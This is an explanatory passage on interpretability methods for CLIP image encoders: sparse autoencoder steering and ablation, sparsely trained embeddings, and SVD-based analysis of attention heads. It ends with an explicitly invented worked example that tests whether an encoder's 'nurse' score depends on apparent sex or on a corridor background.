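Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features inside an encoder without generating images. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder learned 49,152 features. To find out what a feature does, the team set the feature to a high value while CLIP processed ordinary images, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed.

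The team measured the effect by adding up the squared changes in probability. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over four words scores about 0.25. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. These tests show what a feature can do, but they used a value of 150, beyond which nothing changed, and a value that high may put the network in as unusual a state as an optimised image does.

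Removing a feature addresses the question in premise 6 more directly. Joseph and colleagues had CLIP classify photographs of celebrities as men or women, and looked for features more active for blond people. Setting these features to zero in one of the middle layers raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. Zeroing individual neurons in that layer did not improve it. The features for blond hair therefore affected how CLIP classified ordinary photographs, which an optimised image could not have shown.

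However, the effect was small. The published percentages for that group all fit a total of 180 photographs, so the improvement was probably six more correct answers. The results were stronger for text in images. Removing 495 features linked to it raised accuracy from 54 to 79 per cent on the photographs with misleading labels that Materzyńska and colleagues collected, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

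Sparse autoencoders have weaknesses besides the differences between training runs. A feature labelled "nurse" may also respond to other things. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, point out that replacing CLIP's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowers accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent.

Their alternative is to train the encoder itself to have sparse embeddings. They applied a ReLU to the final embedding and enlarged it to 55,296 numbers, of which about 365 are active at a time. Its average accuracy over six classification tests was 75.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 for an ordinary encoder trained on the same data. Since none of the numbers is negative, the score is a sum of contributions that cannot cancel:

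$$\cos(v,t)=\sum_j v_j t_j,\qquad v_j,t_j\ge 0$$

where $v$ and $t$ have length 1. One could read off which shared features give an optimised image its score, and check whether the same ones contribute for photographs. This would work only for encoders trained in this way, though, and would not explain OpenAI's CLIP.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, analyse an existing encoder's weights without using any images. Their method, SITH, examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between image patches. Each head has a matrix $W$ that determines what information it passes on. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

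$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each channel, $u_i$ is the direction the head reads from, $v_i$ is the direction it writes to, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. SITH then describes $v_i$ as a combination of a few phrases' embeddings from CLIP's text network. In an OpenCLIP model, it described one vector with phrases about red things and another with phrases about winter. The images closest to each vector in a large collection mostly fitted these descriptions.

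SITH can also test whether a channel matters. In one test, the photographs showed water birds and land birds, some against the wrong background. The team set $\sigma_i$ to zero for the vectors whose descriptions concerned backgrounds. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing the same number of vectors at random lowered it to 45.1 per cent. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from disturbing the network in general, and it is strong evidence that the encoder used the background to classify these birds.

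The weights show what a head can pass on, but not how much it passes on for a given photograph. The descriptions are also limited by the list of available phrases, and SITH does not cover the layers between the attention heads. Optimising an image does not require such a list. The image could draw attention to an unexpected corridor, and the other methods could then establish whether it matters.

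### A worked case: the nurse in the corridor

In an invented example, a researcher uses a CLIP encoder to optimise TiTok's tokens towards "a nurse", and the resulting image shows a woman in a hospital corridor. The researcher might conclude that the encoder uses both the woman and the corridor when it scores photographs for "a nurse".

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
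| The detail is an accident of one run | 100 random starting points | Few images contain it |
| The detail is a default for any person | The same runs with "a person" | It appears equally often |
| The generator supplied the detail | Another generator, or none | It becomes rare |
| The detail makes no difference in photographs | Matched real photographs | Scores are the same with and without it |
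| The encoder represents the detail but does not use it here | Removing the feature | Classification stays the same |

The researcher generates images from 100 random starting points. Women appear in 92 of the images and corridors in 70, so neither detail is an accident. With "a person" as the phrase, the counts fall to 40 and 5, so these details don't simply appear by default. A held-out encoder also recognises nurses in most of the original images.

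Next, the researcher switches to a generator trained on different photographs. Women still appear in 90 of 100 images, but corridors appear in only 12. The new generator might be bad at producing corridors, so the researcher converts photographs of corridors into its tokens and back. The reconstructed photographs closely match the originals. The corridors therefore seem to have come mainly from the first generator, perhaps because its training photographs often showed uniformed people in corridors.

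Real photographs can settle what the encoder does with each detail. A search for the highest-scoring photographs of nurses returns mostly women, but this could reflect who appears in the collection. The researcher therefore retrieves equal numbers of male and female nurses, in corridors and in other rooms, with similar clothing and poses. The average scores for "a nurse" are:

| | Corridor | Other room |
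|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.281 | 0.280 |
| Men | 0.256 | 0.255 |

The corridor raises the score by 0.001, which is within the margin of error, while the nurse's apparent sex changes it by 0.025. Images of men and women score the same for "a person". The researcher drops the claim about corridors and keeps the one about women.

To find the part of the network responsible, the researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and selects the 20 features that differ most between photographs of men and women in similar clothes. The encoder then classifies 400 new photographs of nurses, half of them men, as either "a nurse" or "a doctor". The autoencoder stays in place throughout so that its reconstruction errors affect every condition.

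| Condition | Women classed as nurses | Men classed as nurses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features removed | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 20 random features removed | 90% | 61% | 29 points |
| 20 selected features removed | 84% | 72% | 12 points |

Removing the selected features reduces the difference by more than half, while removing random ones hardly changes it, so the encoder uses the selected features when it classifies ordinary photographs of nurses. If the difference had stayed at 30 points, the features might have been irrelevant to the choice, or other features might have carried the same information. The researcher would have had to try other layers before concluding that the encoder does not use a nurse's apparent sex.

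The researcher can then test whether the selected features also shaped the optimised images by removing them from the encoder and repeating the optimisation for "a nurse". If women now appear in 55 of 100 images instead of 92, the features that matter for photographs also helped to produce the optimised images. If the figure stays near 92, the optimisation probably relied on other parts of the network to produce images of women.
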